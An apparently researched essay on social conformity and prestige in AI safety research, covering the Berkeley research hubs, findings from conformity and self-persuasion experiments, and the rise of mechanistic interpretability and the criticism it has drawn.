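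When somebody asked why Berkeley had this effect, a commenter under the announcement, apparently Habryka, blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules. He felt a strong need "to adopt certain views" and to display good judgement, and thought the pressure had become harsher when FTX's collapse made funding scarcer. This is the most direct testimony for the view, because it comes from someone at the centre of a hub and links the pressure to money as well as esteem. But Habryka also doubted his own diagnosis, and suspected that he might simply feel alienated as his community became more professional and adopted the status hierarchy of machine learning.

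His colleague Ben Pace had a partly opposite complaint. Pace wanted people in the offices to invest more in one another, and thought they didn't partly because so much of their social life happened elsewhere. It is odd that one of the organisers found too few close ties if such ties are the problem. Pace did share the worry about insincerity. One person there told him they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or trying to learn how "the system of reward" worked, because both kinds asked similar questions.

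Some researchers disputed Habryka's claim that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. One commenter put the figure at 10 to 20 per cent. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, agreed that some of his own work fitted the description and defended it as worthwhile, but thought it "pretty wild" to describe all of DeepMind's work that way. Another commenter suspected that the two sides meant different people by "the field".

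A participant in MATS said that talking to other alignment researchers at the offices had more than tripled how fast they learned. Another commenter understood that the organisations there had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funding that supported Lightcone. If so, the closure did little to break up the network, and we can't learn from it how breaking up the network would have changed people's views.

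Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mostly hosts events and programmes. When a reader asked in 2025 how it differed from the offices, Lightcone replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes social relations much less "sycophantic". It also has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, and its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. If this is right, the terms a hub sets for using its space may matter more than closeness itself. But this is the organisers' own account, and nobody at Constellation, another Berkeley workspace, or at LISA, a shared office in London, seems to have published anything as frank about the social environment there.

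More recent testimony is weaker. An anonymous reader commented under a 2026 article in Transformer that AI safety organisations make people who don't subscribe to "doom thinking" feel crazy or ostracised. Another reader agreed, but neither named an organisation or described an incident.

### Habits of conversation

Some common habits in the field could put pressure on people in a close network to adopt its way of thinking. People have described most of these habits, but their effects on belief are largely inferred.

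People in AI safety like to ask one another for their *timelines*, meaning when they expect human-level AI, and their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Hendrix recalls that Chuck Schumer tried to get everyone at a US Senate forum on AI to give a p(doom). A newcomer who is asked for one at a first meeting probably hasn't built a model that produces a probability, so it is easiest to repeat someone else's number. The other person can also roughly tell from the answer which camp the newcomer belongs to.

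The question encourages people to think of catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, some interviewees took "existential catastrophe" to mean a takeover by AI and others took it to mean permanent damage to society, so two people could give the same number and fear different things. People can decline to give an exact number. When the interviewer asked when human-level AI would arrive, Filan said that the next ten years were possible but that exact numbers wouldn't add much. A newcomer at a party may find it harder to say this than an established researcher like Filan.

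Specialised vocabulary saves time, as one of its critics conceded in the interviews, but it also lets people sound as if they understand more than they do. Pace remembered someone who joined the offices and was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they said they didn't know much about Yudkowsky and had picked up the phrase from a colleague. This is a well-documented case of imitation because the speaker admitted it, but it doesn't show unearned conviction, since they didn't try to defend the phrase.

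Quick criticism of half-formed ideas could also favour established agendas. Someone who proposes a variation on AI control can reuse other people's replies to the usual objections, while someone with a new idea has to come up with replies on the spot. Some of the people interviewed in Berkeley held ideas back for fear of the response, but it is only an inference that anybody took up a standard agenda instead. Transformer lists fast, detailed discussion among LessWrong's strengths. Criticism may also work against imitation by exposing people who can't defend the agenda they have copied, as happened when the visitor questioned the graduate in Berkeley.

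The evidence is best for invitation-only spaces. Pace said that Lightcone invited people whose work it respected and people in good standing in the wider community, which could mean having a wide readership or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. In the final year, he chose mostly by good standing. Lightcone got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker SFF and, in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A grant could therefore help someone get into an office paid for by the same funders, where they could meet people who might help with the next grant.

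Reputation and funding clearly affected who got in, but it is much less clear whether anybody changed their views to qualify. One of the organisers said in the comments that they regularly tried to welcome people from poorly connected countries and organisations, even when they weren't excited about the person's work.

### What closeness is good for

Hubs and close networks exist partly because they are useful. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who expect superintelligence within a decade have good reason to care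 about these delays. But if recruiters find it so much easier to hire people they know, newcomers have good reason to get to know them.

Hubs can also protect people from pressure elsewhere. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A student in such a department who worried about AI might have kept quiet for years, then met the first colleagues who took the worry seriously in Berkeley. This would explain why Romeo felt he was coming home, even if his beliefs had not changed.

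If so, researchers who leave a hub may only exchange one pressure for another. The argument is weaker now that AI safety has become, according to Saphra, a very popular subject among university students. It may still apply to some people in departments or countries where nobody else works on AI safety.

### Selection and influence

A visitor who finds that everybody in a hub agrees can't tell whether the hub changed their minds, attracted people who already agreed, or lost those who disagreed. Suppose that 100 researchers join a hub and 60 favour its main agenda. If 30 of the 40 doubters leave over the next two years and nobody changes their mind, 60 of the remaining 70 will favour the agenda. Surveys at the beginning and end would show support rising from 60 to 86 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for persuasion. Habryka noticed that many people he had once considered promising contributors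 now wanted to stay away from the Berkeley community, so some doubters probably do leave or stay away.

To measure influence, a study would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave. It would also need a comparison group, because researchers everywhere change their minds as AI changes. The mentorship programmes could provide one. A programme could ask applicants how confident they are in a mentor's agenda when they apply, and ask them again a year later, whether or not they got in. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be fairly similar. If those who got in became much more confident than those who narrowly missed out, the programme probably influenced them. If the two groups remained equally confident, the programme mainly attracted people who already believed in the agenda.

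A difference between these groups could still come from good arguments or experience of the research. A programme could isolate the effect of living and working together by using a lottery to assign fellows with the same mentor to a shared office in Berkeley or to remote work. If the Berkeley fellows became more confident than the remote fellows but were no better at explaining their reasons, this would be strong evidence that the hub was responsible. If both groups changed equally, the mentor would be a more likely cause than the shared office.

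## Does publicly supporting an agenda make people believe in it?

No published experiment seems to test whether alignment researchers come to believe in an agenda after praising it to fit in. Many similar experiments in psychology and economics, mostly on students, suggest that the answer depends on how people show their support. People who merely go along with a group often keep their own opinion, at least when the facts are clear, but those who argue for a position tend to become slightly more confident in it, even when they know it was assigned at random.

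### Going along with a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each participant sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of these trials, and that the average was 25 per cent across 44 close replications.

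Asch's participants answered in front of the group, so their answers don't show what they believed. When Asch interviewed them, a few seemed to have seen the lines as the group described them. Many others had concluded that the group must be right and their own eyes wrong, and some had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. We can't be sure how far to trust these explanations, because admitting to poor eyesight is less embarrassing than admitting to cowardice. Participants made far fewer errors in a variation where they heard the group's answers but wrote their own privately.

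In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tried to separate the effects of normative and informational influence, terms they introduced. About 100 students judged lines, both in view and from memory. On 24 of the judgements, the rest of the group appeared to give a wrong answer. Students who answered face to face made about seven errors on average. Those who answered anonymously, by pressing a button behind a partition, still made about six. Embarrassment therefore explained only a small part of the conformity.

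When Deutsch and Gerard offered a prize to the most accurate groups, the students behind partitions became less accurate, making about twelve errors, apparently because they now felt some loyalty to the group. Students who had written down their own answer before hearing anyone else's made far fewer errors. The anonymous answers are better evidence of private belief than Asch's spoken ones, but an answer given seconds after hearing a group may not reflect a lasting belief.

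Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five students whom the researchers had told to give wrong answers on six of the ten trials. Participants who received only a fixed fee were wrong on 33 per cent of those trials, and those who also earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong on 25 per cent. Some participants without the bonus must therefore have known the right answer, or could have found it by looking harder. The errors that remained with the bonus are harder to interpret, because a franc may not be enough to outweigh the embarrassment of contradicting five people.

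Franzen and Mader then asked the same people about Swiss politics. When the others said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the others said they shouldn't. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This gap compares groups pushed in opposite directions, and nobody answered without a group, so it doesn't show how many people departed from their own opinion. Participants then filled in a questionnaire in separate rooms. Franzen and Mader could have asked about trade unions again in private at that point, but they used the questionnaire to measure personality and intelligence.

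Participants who scored higher on a scale of the need for social approval didn't conform noticeably more overall, although there was a weak relationship among women. This is some evidence against the view that people conform because they want approval, but the scale had only ten questions, and the others in the room were strangers. Turner wanted the respect of particular researchers he admired, which is different from wanting everybody to like him.

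### Questions without a clear answer

Alignment researchers can't check an agenda as easily as Asch's participants could see that their group was wrong, so an older experiment by Muzafer Sherif may be a better guide. A stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. Sherif asked people how far it moved, and those who judged together soon converged on a shared estimate, which differed from one group to another. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, note that participants kept to their group's estimate even when they later judged alone. The estimates often persisted as new participants replaced the old ones.

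These participants seem to have accepted the group's answer privately. They had almost no other evidence, so this was reasonable, although the light wasn't moving. In a similar experiment with sounds, described by Echterhoff and colleagues, people held more firmly to an estimate if they had formed it with a member of a group they already belonged to than if they had formed it with a stranger. They were also much more likely to try to convert others to it. If the same is true of research agendas, a view that fellows work out with friends in a shared office should last longer than one they pick up from strangers at a conference. But fellows have papers and arguments as well as one another's opinions, so they should depend less on the group than people in a dark room do.

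Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked 58 people about a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information against their opinion. Some people in the discussions may have been persuaded by new arguments rather than by pressure to conform. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite an experiment with no discussion, in which people changed their political attitudes when a group unanimously disagreed with them, and the change lasted afterwards.

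### Describing things the way an audience likes

A fellow describing an experiment with mixed results to a colleague who loves interpretability will probably dwell on the encouraging parts. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes tested whether people who adjust a message to suit their listener later believe it.

Higgins and Rholes asked participants to read about a man whose behavior could seem good or bad, such as adventurous or reckless. Participants then wrote a description of him for somebody who supposedly knew him and had to guess who he was. They wrote kinder descriptions if they had heard that this person liked him. When later asked to recall the original text, they remembered it as closer to their own description than it was. This happened even if they first tried to recall it two weeks later. It didn't happen if they had expected to write a description but never wrote one.

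Echterhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 65 students in Cologne. This time, ten minutes after the students had written their descriptions, an experimenter told them whether the reader had identified the right man. Two coders then rated how positive each student's recollection was, from −5 to +5. Among students who thought the reader had succeeded, those writing for someone who liked the man averaged 0.84 and those writing for someone who disliked him averaged −0.63. Among students who thought the reader had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, which did not differ reliably. The students had slanted their descriptions before they heard the result, so the slanting alone can't have been enough to change their memories.

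In two further experiments, students' memories shifted towards their descriptions when they wrote for a member of their own group, but not when they wrote for an outsider. The difference depended on whether they trusted the reader's judgement of other people. Pinelli and colleagues (2022) cite a later argument that people's memories can shift without their writing a message, as long as they regard the other person as an authority and feel they share a view with that person.

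A fellow who praises an agenda to please a funder they distrust will probably remember the evidence fairly accurately. If they praise it to please a mentor they admire, they may later remember the results as better than they were. The mentor's influence is hard to classify as normative or informational, because the fellow adjusts the message to suit the mentor but believes it because they trust them.

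Knowing that you are slanting a message only partly protects you from being influenced by it. Echterhoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alexander Todorov explicitly told some participants to tailor their message to the audience. Their opinion of the man did not shift, but their memory of the text still did. Similarly, a fellow asked for an opinion on interpretability could discount their own flattery of it and still remember the encouraging results better than the others.

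All these participants formed an impression of a stranger from a short, ambiguous text. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that the participants had no opinion of him before they learned what the reader thought. The results therefore apply better to newcomers than to people who arrive with well-developed doubts. The results also concern memories of a person's behaviour, and no one seems to have checked whether the same thing happens with technical claims.

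### Arguing for a side chosen at random

The effect of arguing for a view is hard to study in ordinary life, because people mostly argue for what they already believe. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. Debaters know the assignment is random, so they have no reason to treat it as a sign that their side is right.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then answered questions privately before speaking. They answered similar questions after the debate, which lasted about an hour.

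Some questions were about facts that would help one side. In a debate over whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved their chance of winning money. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the debate.

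| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence that one side would win elsewhere | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

Before the debate, the gaps in factual belief and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. The confidence figure after the debate comes only from the two online competitions, where the gap before the debate was 6.9 points.

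Each gap is between people who argued opposite sides. Neutral judges at the online competitions gave factual estimates between those of the two sides, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that both sides had moved about equally. A debater who would otherwise have given a claim that helped their side a 50 per cent chance of being true therefore gave it about 54 per cent. This is far less than the change from 5 to 60 per cent that would count as serious unearned conviction about an agenda, but the shift took only 15 minutes, on a subject the debaters hadn't chosen.

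Debaters remained biased towards their assigned side after hearing the other side's arguments. Online debaters could list more opposing arguments after the debate than before it (an average of 3.5, up from 2.8), but the two sides remained about as far apart. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters did shrink, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, whereas the debate kept reinforcing their assigned side. On the second day of the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs between the assigned sides was still about 80 per cent as large as just after the debates.

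The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters (about 4 points) than among less experienced ones (about 10 points), but the two groups were equally biased about which side would win. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The judges, most of them experienced debaters, predicted the bias fairly well, so people in the debating community seem to know about the bias but still show it.

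One cause is that people prepare one-sided arguments and don't correct for the imbalance. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the effect on confidence. Someone writing a grant application for an interpretability project will also spend more time thinking of reasons for it than against it, and may later find the case strong because so many of the reasons that come to mind are favourable.

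Schwardmann and colleagues caution that debating is extremely competitive and that people trying to reach agreement may behave differently. The effects they found were, on average, about a fifth as large as those in laboratory studies of the same thing. They couldn't test what happens to someone who argues for the same position for months, as a fellow does.

### The essay experiments

An older explanation for why people come to believe what they say is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory, thought people could relieve this discomfort by changing their beliefs. In an experiment published in 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith asked students to tell somebody that a boring task had been enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task more highly than those who received $20, supposedly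 because $20 was a good enough reason to lie. On this theory, researchers should be more likely to come to believe their own praise of an agenda if they had little obvious reason to give it.

Later experimenters mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this version of the theory with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They asked two groups to argue for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. They reminded one group that they were free to refuse and told the other to begin. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies the university should consider.

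After writing, the students rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 to 9. Those who had freely argued for it averaged 2.60, and those who had followed instructions averaged 2.66. According to the theory, the first group should have been more favourable. But both groups were more favourable than students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14. The difference between 2.60 and 2.14 is about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the effect on debaters, although the two studies measured different things.

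The replication therefore casts doubt on the idea that people's words affect their beliefs only when they feel free to refuse. If anything, it supports the simpler idea that arguing for something makes people like it more, and suggests that a fellow who has to defend an agenda as part of the job could be affected as much as one who volunteers.

Some critics thought the test of free choice was unfair, because the students who followed instructions still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (*When Replication Fails*, 2024) answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in the equivalent group, and that researchers had still counted those studies as support for dissonance theory. They added that they had tested one common method and hadn't set out to disprove the theory altogether. Most of the earlier studies were also very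 small, and one of the originals had ten people in each group.

It is unclear why the essays changed students' views. Students who had argued for the policy felt more conflicted than those who had written about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had freely argued for it, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to explain if discomfort was causing the change. Vaidis and colleagues still consider dissonance a possible explanation, but think the students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Some students may also have wanted to look consistent, since they gave their opinion immediately after handing in the essay.

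The students who argued for the policy still strongly opposed it. Writing one favourable essay probably won't turn someone who thinks interpretability is hopeless into an enthusiast, but the experiments give more reason to worry about people who have no firm view yet.

### Feeling that one understands

The graduate who couldn't answer the visitor's question may have overestimated how well they understood the agenda. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people often make this mistake with everyday objects. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how each one works. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower.

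Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found much less of it when they asked about simple facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking a dish. People usually know whether they can name a capital, but find it harder to tell whether they can explain a mechanism, partly because being able to name a device's parts may make them think they know how the parts work together. A newcomer to interpretability who can talk about features and circuits could easily make the same mistake.

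Other people's knowledge can add to the illusion. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented natural phenomena, such as a kind of glowing rock. Sometimes they said that scientists fully understood the phenomenon and sometimes that scientists couldn't yet explain it. Participants never heard an explanation, but they rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists had one. The difference disappeared when participants heard that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

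If the illusion depends on access to the explanation, hubs may increase it, because an expert who understands the agenda often sits a few desks away. Someone who says "I understand this" may partly mean that they could soon find out, which isn't always a mistake, since a fellow with a helpful mentor usually could. But the fellow is mistaken to act as though they have already checked the reasoning, and if the mentor is also relying on somebody else, this becomes a problem for everyone.

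In his 2010 essay *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers who admire an author tend to assume that an obscure passage must mean something important. They work hard to find a meaning worthy of the author, and often succeed. If they fail, they may conclude that the passage is even deeper than they thought. They then see other admirers making the same effort and take this as further evidence of depth. Turner's habit of blaming himself whenever a respected person confused him is close to what Sperber describes.

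Sperber's readers are being reasonable, since a layperson would be right to assume that an incomprehensible paper by a great physicist means something. But nonsense by someone with the same reputation would look much the same. Sperber argued from examples rather than from an experiment. Willer's students privately gave the nonsensical essay poor marks, which is some evidence against the effect, but they didn't already admire its supposed author and hadn't spent years among people who did.

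### From vocabulary to conviction

These experiments suggest how a new researcher might come to hold an unearned conviction without deciding to. The researcher picks up the agenda's vocabulary, defends the agenda to others, thinks mostly of reasons in its favour, and finally mistakes the group's understanding for their own. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

People in the field pick up phrases from one another, as the newcomer at the Lightcone Offices admitted, but there is only weak, indirect evidence that this affects what they believe. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen or heard it before. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found that this tendency weakened but didn't disappear when people processed the information as questions. A fellow who often hears that nobody can trust an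 AI system without reading its internals may therefore find the claim increasingly plausible. But a word such as "circuit" isn't a claim, and the fellow can use it while disagreeing with everything interpretability researchers say about safety.

There is good evidence that defending a view increases confidence in it. The debaters and the essay writers both moved towards positions they hadn't chosen, in large studies that assigned people at random. But the effects were small, and nobody knows whether they grow when people repeat the same arguments for a year or whether most of the change happens in the first week.

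There is fairly good evidence that people who have to defend a view come up with one-sided reasons, and that this explains part of their extra confidence in it. Researchers have some protection that debaters lack, because they run experiments that can fail and have time to look for objections. But they also have more to lose if the agenda turns out to be wrong, since their future jobs may depend on it.

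The last step is plausible but has the least direct support. Sloman and Rabb showed that people feel they understand something better when others understand it, but they didn't test whether people then became more confident in a disputed claim. Having to explain something can also have the opposite effect and make people less sure they understand it, as it did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. A fellow might become more sure of interpretability if they only have to say why it is important, but less sure if they have to explain how it would catch a deceptive model.

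No experiment has followed the same people through all four steps, but the results make it unlikely that people who conform keep their private views entirely unchanged, as they do in Bernheim's model. The model may be right about a dinner guest who nods and changes the subject, but it is less likely to be right about fellows, who spend a lot of time arguing for an agenda to people they trust when they give talks, write applications and recruit friends.

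### An experiment with fellows

A mentorship programme could test part of this in an afternoon. It could randomly assign fellows to prepare a short talk for or against an agenda, then privately ask all of them how likely several relevant claims are. If those who argued for the agenda gave higher probabilities, the effect found in debaters would also apply to alignment. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

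A longer experiment could test whether mentors change what fellows privately believe. The programme would find applicants who would be happy with either of two mentors with different agendas, and whom both mentors would accept. It would then assign each applicant to one of the two by coin toss. Fellows would state their private beliefs before learning their assignment, at the end of the programme, and six months later. An outside team should collect the answers and promise not to show them to mentors or funders.

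The questions would need to have answers. For example, the team could hide a flaw in a model, and ask fellows for the probability that researchers using interpretability tools will find it within two weeks. It could then run the exercise and reward accuracy with the rule that Schwardmann and colleagues used, in which the chance of winning a prize is

1 − (R − r/100)²

Here r is the probability that the fellow reports, as a percentage, and R is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A fellow who believes the probability is 70 per cent and says so expects to win the prize 79 per cent of the time. Exaggerating to 90 per cent would lower this to 75 per cent. So fellows do best by reporting what they believe.

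The programme would also have to measure understanding, because a good mentor should change a fellow's mind. Fellows could write down how the agenda is supposed to reduce the danger from AI and what result would count against it, and outside experts could grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If fellows became more confident in their mentor's agenda and also gave better answers and predictions, they probably learned something. If they became more confident without improving, that would be evidence of unearned conviction. If they praised the agenda in seminars while their private answers stayed the same, they would be hiding their doubts.

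The main difficulty is finding enough people. At the usual statistical threshold, a simple comparison would need about 460 fellows to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on debaters' factual beliefs. That is more than three times the number who received offers from MATS for summer 2026. Adjusting for each fellow's starting beliefs could halve the number needed, if those beliefs predict the later ones well, but that is still nearly two full cohorts. One cohort might be enough if 12 weeks with a mentor has twice the effect of 15 minutes of debate preparation.

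Several programmes could pool their fellows, but some mentors would reasonably refuse to have fellows assigned to them at random. Applicants who would accept either mentor are also probably less committed than most, and may be easier to influence.

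## Does an agenda's prestige reflect its merit?

Copying admired researchers does much less harm if their prestige reflects merit. In AI safety, it is hard to check whether it does, because people disagree about which agendas are good. Computer science as a whole at least has good records of where researchers trained, who hired them and what they published.

### How ideas spread from prestigious departments

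Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, used these records to study how research topics spread. (Allison Morgan, the lead author, is not the Morgan of the experiment with coloured dots.) They knew where 5,032 professors had trained and where they worked, across all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They also had a list of about 200,000 publications by 2,583 of these professors.

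They measured a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates, ranking departments so that as few professors as possible worked at a higher-ranked department than the one that had trained them. Only 12 per cent did, and just 18 departments had trained half of all the professors.

Morgan and colleagues then looked at how five topics reached new departments. They counted a topic as arriving through hiring if the first person in a department to publish on it was a recruit who already worked on it. Otherwise, somebody already in the department had taken it up. Of 241 arrivals, 88 (37 per cent) came through hiring. They then shuffled the papers' titles and counted again to find out how many to expect by chance.

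| Topic | Arrivals through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring clearly helped to spread the first four topics. It had no detectable effect on the spread of deep learning, perhaps because the idea was so popular, or so good, that existing professors took it up without a recruit to introduce it. When hiring brought a topic to a university, the recruit came from a more prestigious one 81 per cent of the time. But few professors move to more prestigious universities, so recruits would mostly carry topics to less prestigious ones whatever the topics' merits.

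The evidence that prestige gives ideas an unfair advantage comes from a simulation. Morgan and colleagues started an idea in one department and represented its quality as a fixed probability of passing along each hiring link between departments. High-quality ideas spread widely almost wherever they started, but weaker ones went much further if they started in a prestigious department. Letting ideas also jump at random to unconnected departments, as they might through conferences or social media, helped the least prestigious departments only modestly.

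They found that an idea's reach depended on a single quantity,

p* = −p / log(1 − d)

Here d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Two ideas with the same p* travel about equally far. Since −log(1 − d) is about 0.105 for the top tenth and 0.693 for the fifth tenth, an idea from the middle of the ranking must be about 6.6 times as likely to pass along each link to travel about as far as one from the top.

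The simulation shows what could happen if good ideas were equally likely to start anywhere. If prestigious departments have better ideas, some of their advantage is deserved. Also, p measures how readily people take up an idea, not whether it is right. An alignment agenda that is easy to explain and quick to start on could have a high p and still do nothing to make AI safer.

Mentorship programmes in AI safety probably work somewhat like these hiring links, because fellows take a mentor's topic to their next job and some later become mentors. Nobody seems to have mapped this network. The best evidence on whether prestige follows merit in the field comes from the histories of two agendas, one that grew very quickly and one that stayed small.

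### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

Developers decide how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and they can't read the result as they would a program. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside a network for *features*, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, and *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a step of the computation. For example, a language model given "ABABA" can predict "B" because one component finds an earlier "A" and what came after it. Researchers test such an explanation by altering the component and checking whether the prediction changes. Many hope that these methods will one day detect a model that behaves well in tests but pursues goals of its own.

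Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, while at OpenAI. Members of his team then moved to Anthropic, where they turned from image models to language models. Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

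Newcomers seem to have been especially keen on mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) quote a professor at Cornell Tech who found that people who hadn't yet started a PhD were most excited about it. This is one professor's impression, and it doesn't explain why they were excited.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's own explanation is mostly about money and company. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they write. The pizza is a reference to student societies that discuss AI risk over meals. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants, and MATS had become a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Anthropic also had a strong influence on what people worked on. When it published promising results with *sparse autoencoders* in 2023, a flurry of papers from other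 groups followed. (A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers train to redescribe a model's tangled activity as a few active features out of a very long list.)

The agenda also attracted people for reasons unrelated to prestige. A beginner can study a small model on modest equipment and get results within weeks, which is much harder in agent foundations, and some people enjoy taking complicated things apart.

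These explanations are difficult to separate because they reinforce one another. Grants pay for mentors, mentors produce papers, and funders take the papers as evidence that the work is going well. A funder or mentor may also have backed interpretability because it looked promising, in which case the newcomers who followed the money were indirectly following someone's judgement of merit.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

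Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. In the strictest sense, it describes work that identifies the causal steps by which a model turns input into output. More loosely, it can mean any study of a model's internals. It can also mean any work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, or all interpretability research.

The third meaning is the most interesting here because it depends on who did the work. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, had studied the insides of language models since about 2016. They had their own workshops and used many of the same methods as the newer community. That community came largely from outside the field, was worried about existential risk, and until mid-2023 mostly shared its findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops.

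In a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct", and pointed to its culture and research taste. Nanda counted one technique as mechanistic but not the earlier study credited in the guide as its source. Jacob Andreas, an established researcher, wrote that the difference seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

The apparent evidence that group membership mattered more than method comes partly from how Saphra and Wiegreffe did the sorting. They grouped papers by their lead authors' backgrounds and networks, so it isn't surprising that the groups differed socially. Both researchers had also published in the older tradition, whose members were annoyed to see newcomers get the credit for rediscovering their methods.

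Many of these older researchers then began calling their own work mechanistic. They had been studying interpretability for years, so they can't have become interested in it by copying a fashionable group, although they did copy its word. Counting papers that contain "mechanistic" would therefore overestimate how many people had changed direction. The relabelling may even have been useful. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how the clash led to a productive exchange in which both communities re-examined their methods.

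The split still had a downside. The older researchers had used *probes*, simple tools that test whether a model's activity contains some piece of information, and had learned that an impressive result can mean little without a baseline. Some probes had seemed to extract more from random data than from a trained model. In October 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that sparse autoencoders had many of the same problems. A newcomer who followed only the most admired people in mechanistic interpretability could easily have missed this, which would fit the argument about insularity. But the newcomer might have missed it because they didn't know the older literature, not because its authors lacked status.

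### Criticism and a change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trouble with sparse autoencoders soon afterwards, and in March 2025 it announced that it would give them a lower priority. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and argued that interpretability would also help scientists understand patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins.

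*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) argued that a decade of research had produced roughly nothing of lasting use. The newsletter version said DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but the version published on the AI Frontiers website more accurately limits this to sparse autoencoders.

They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a modern model, which takes up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Any explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also describe several disappointing results. In one, researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried different text. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a large model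 used for one task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

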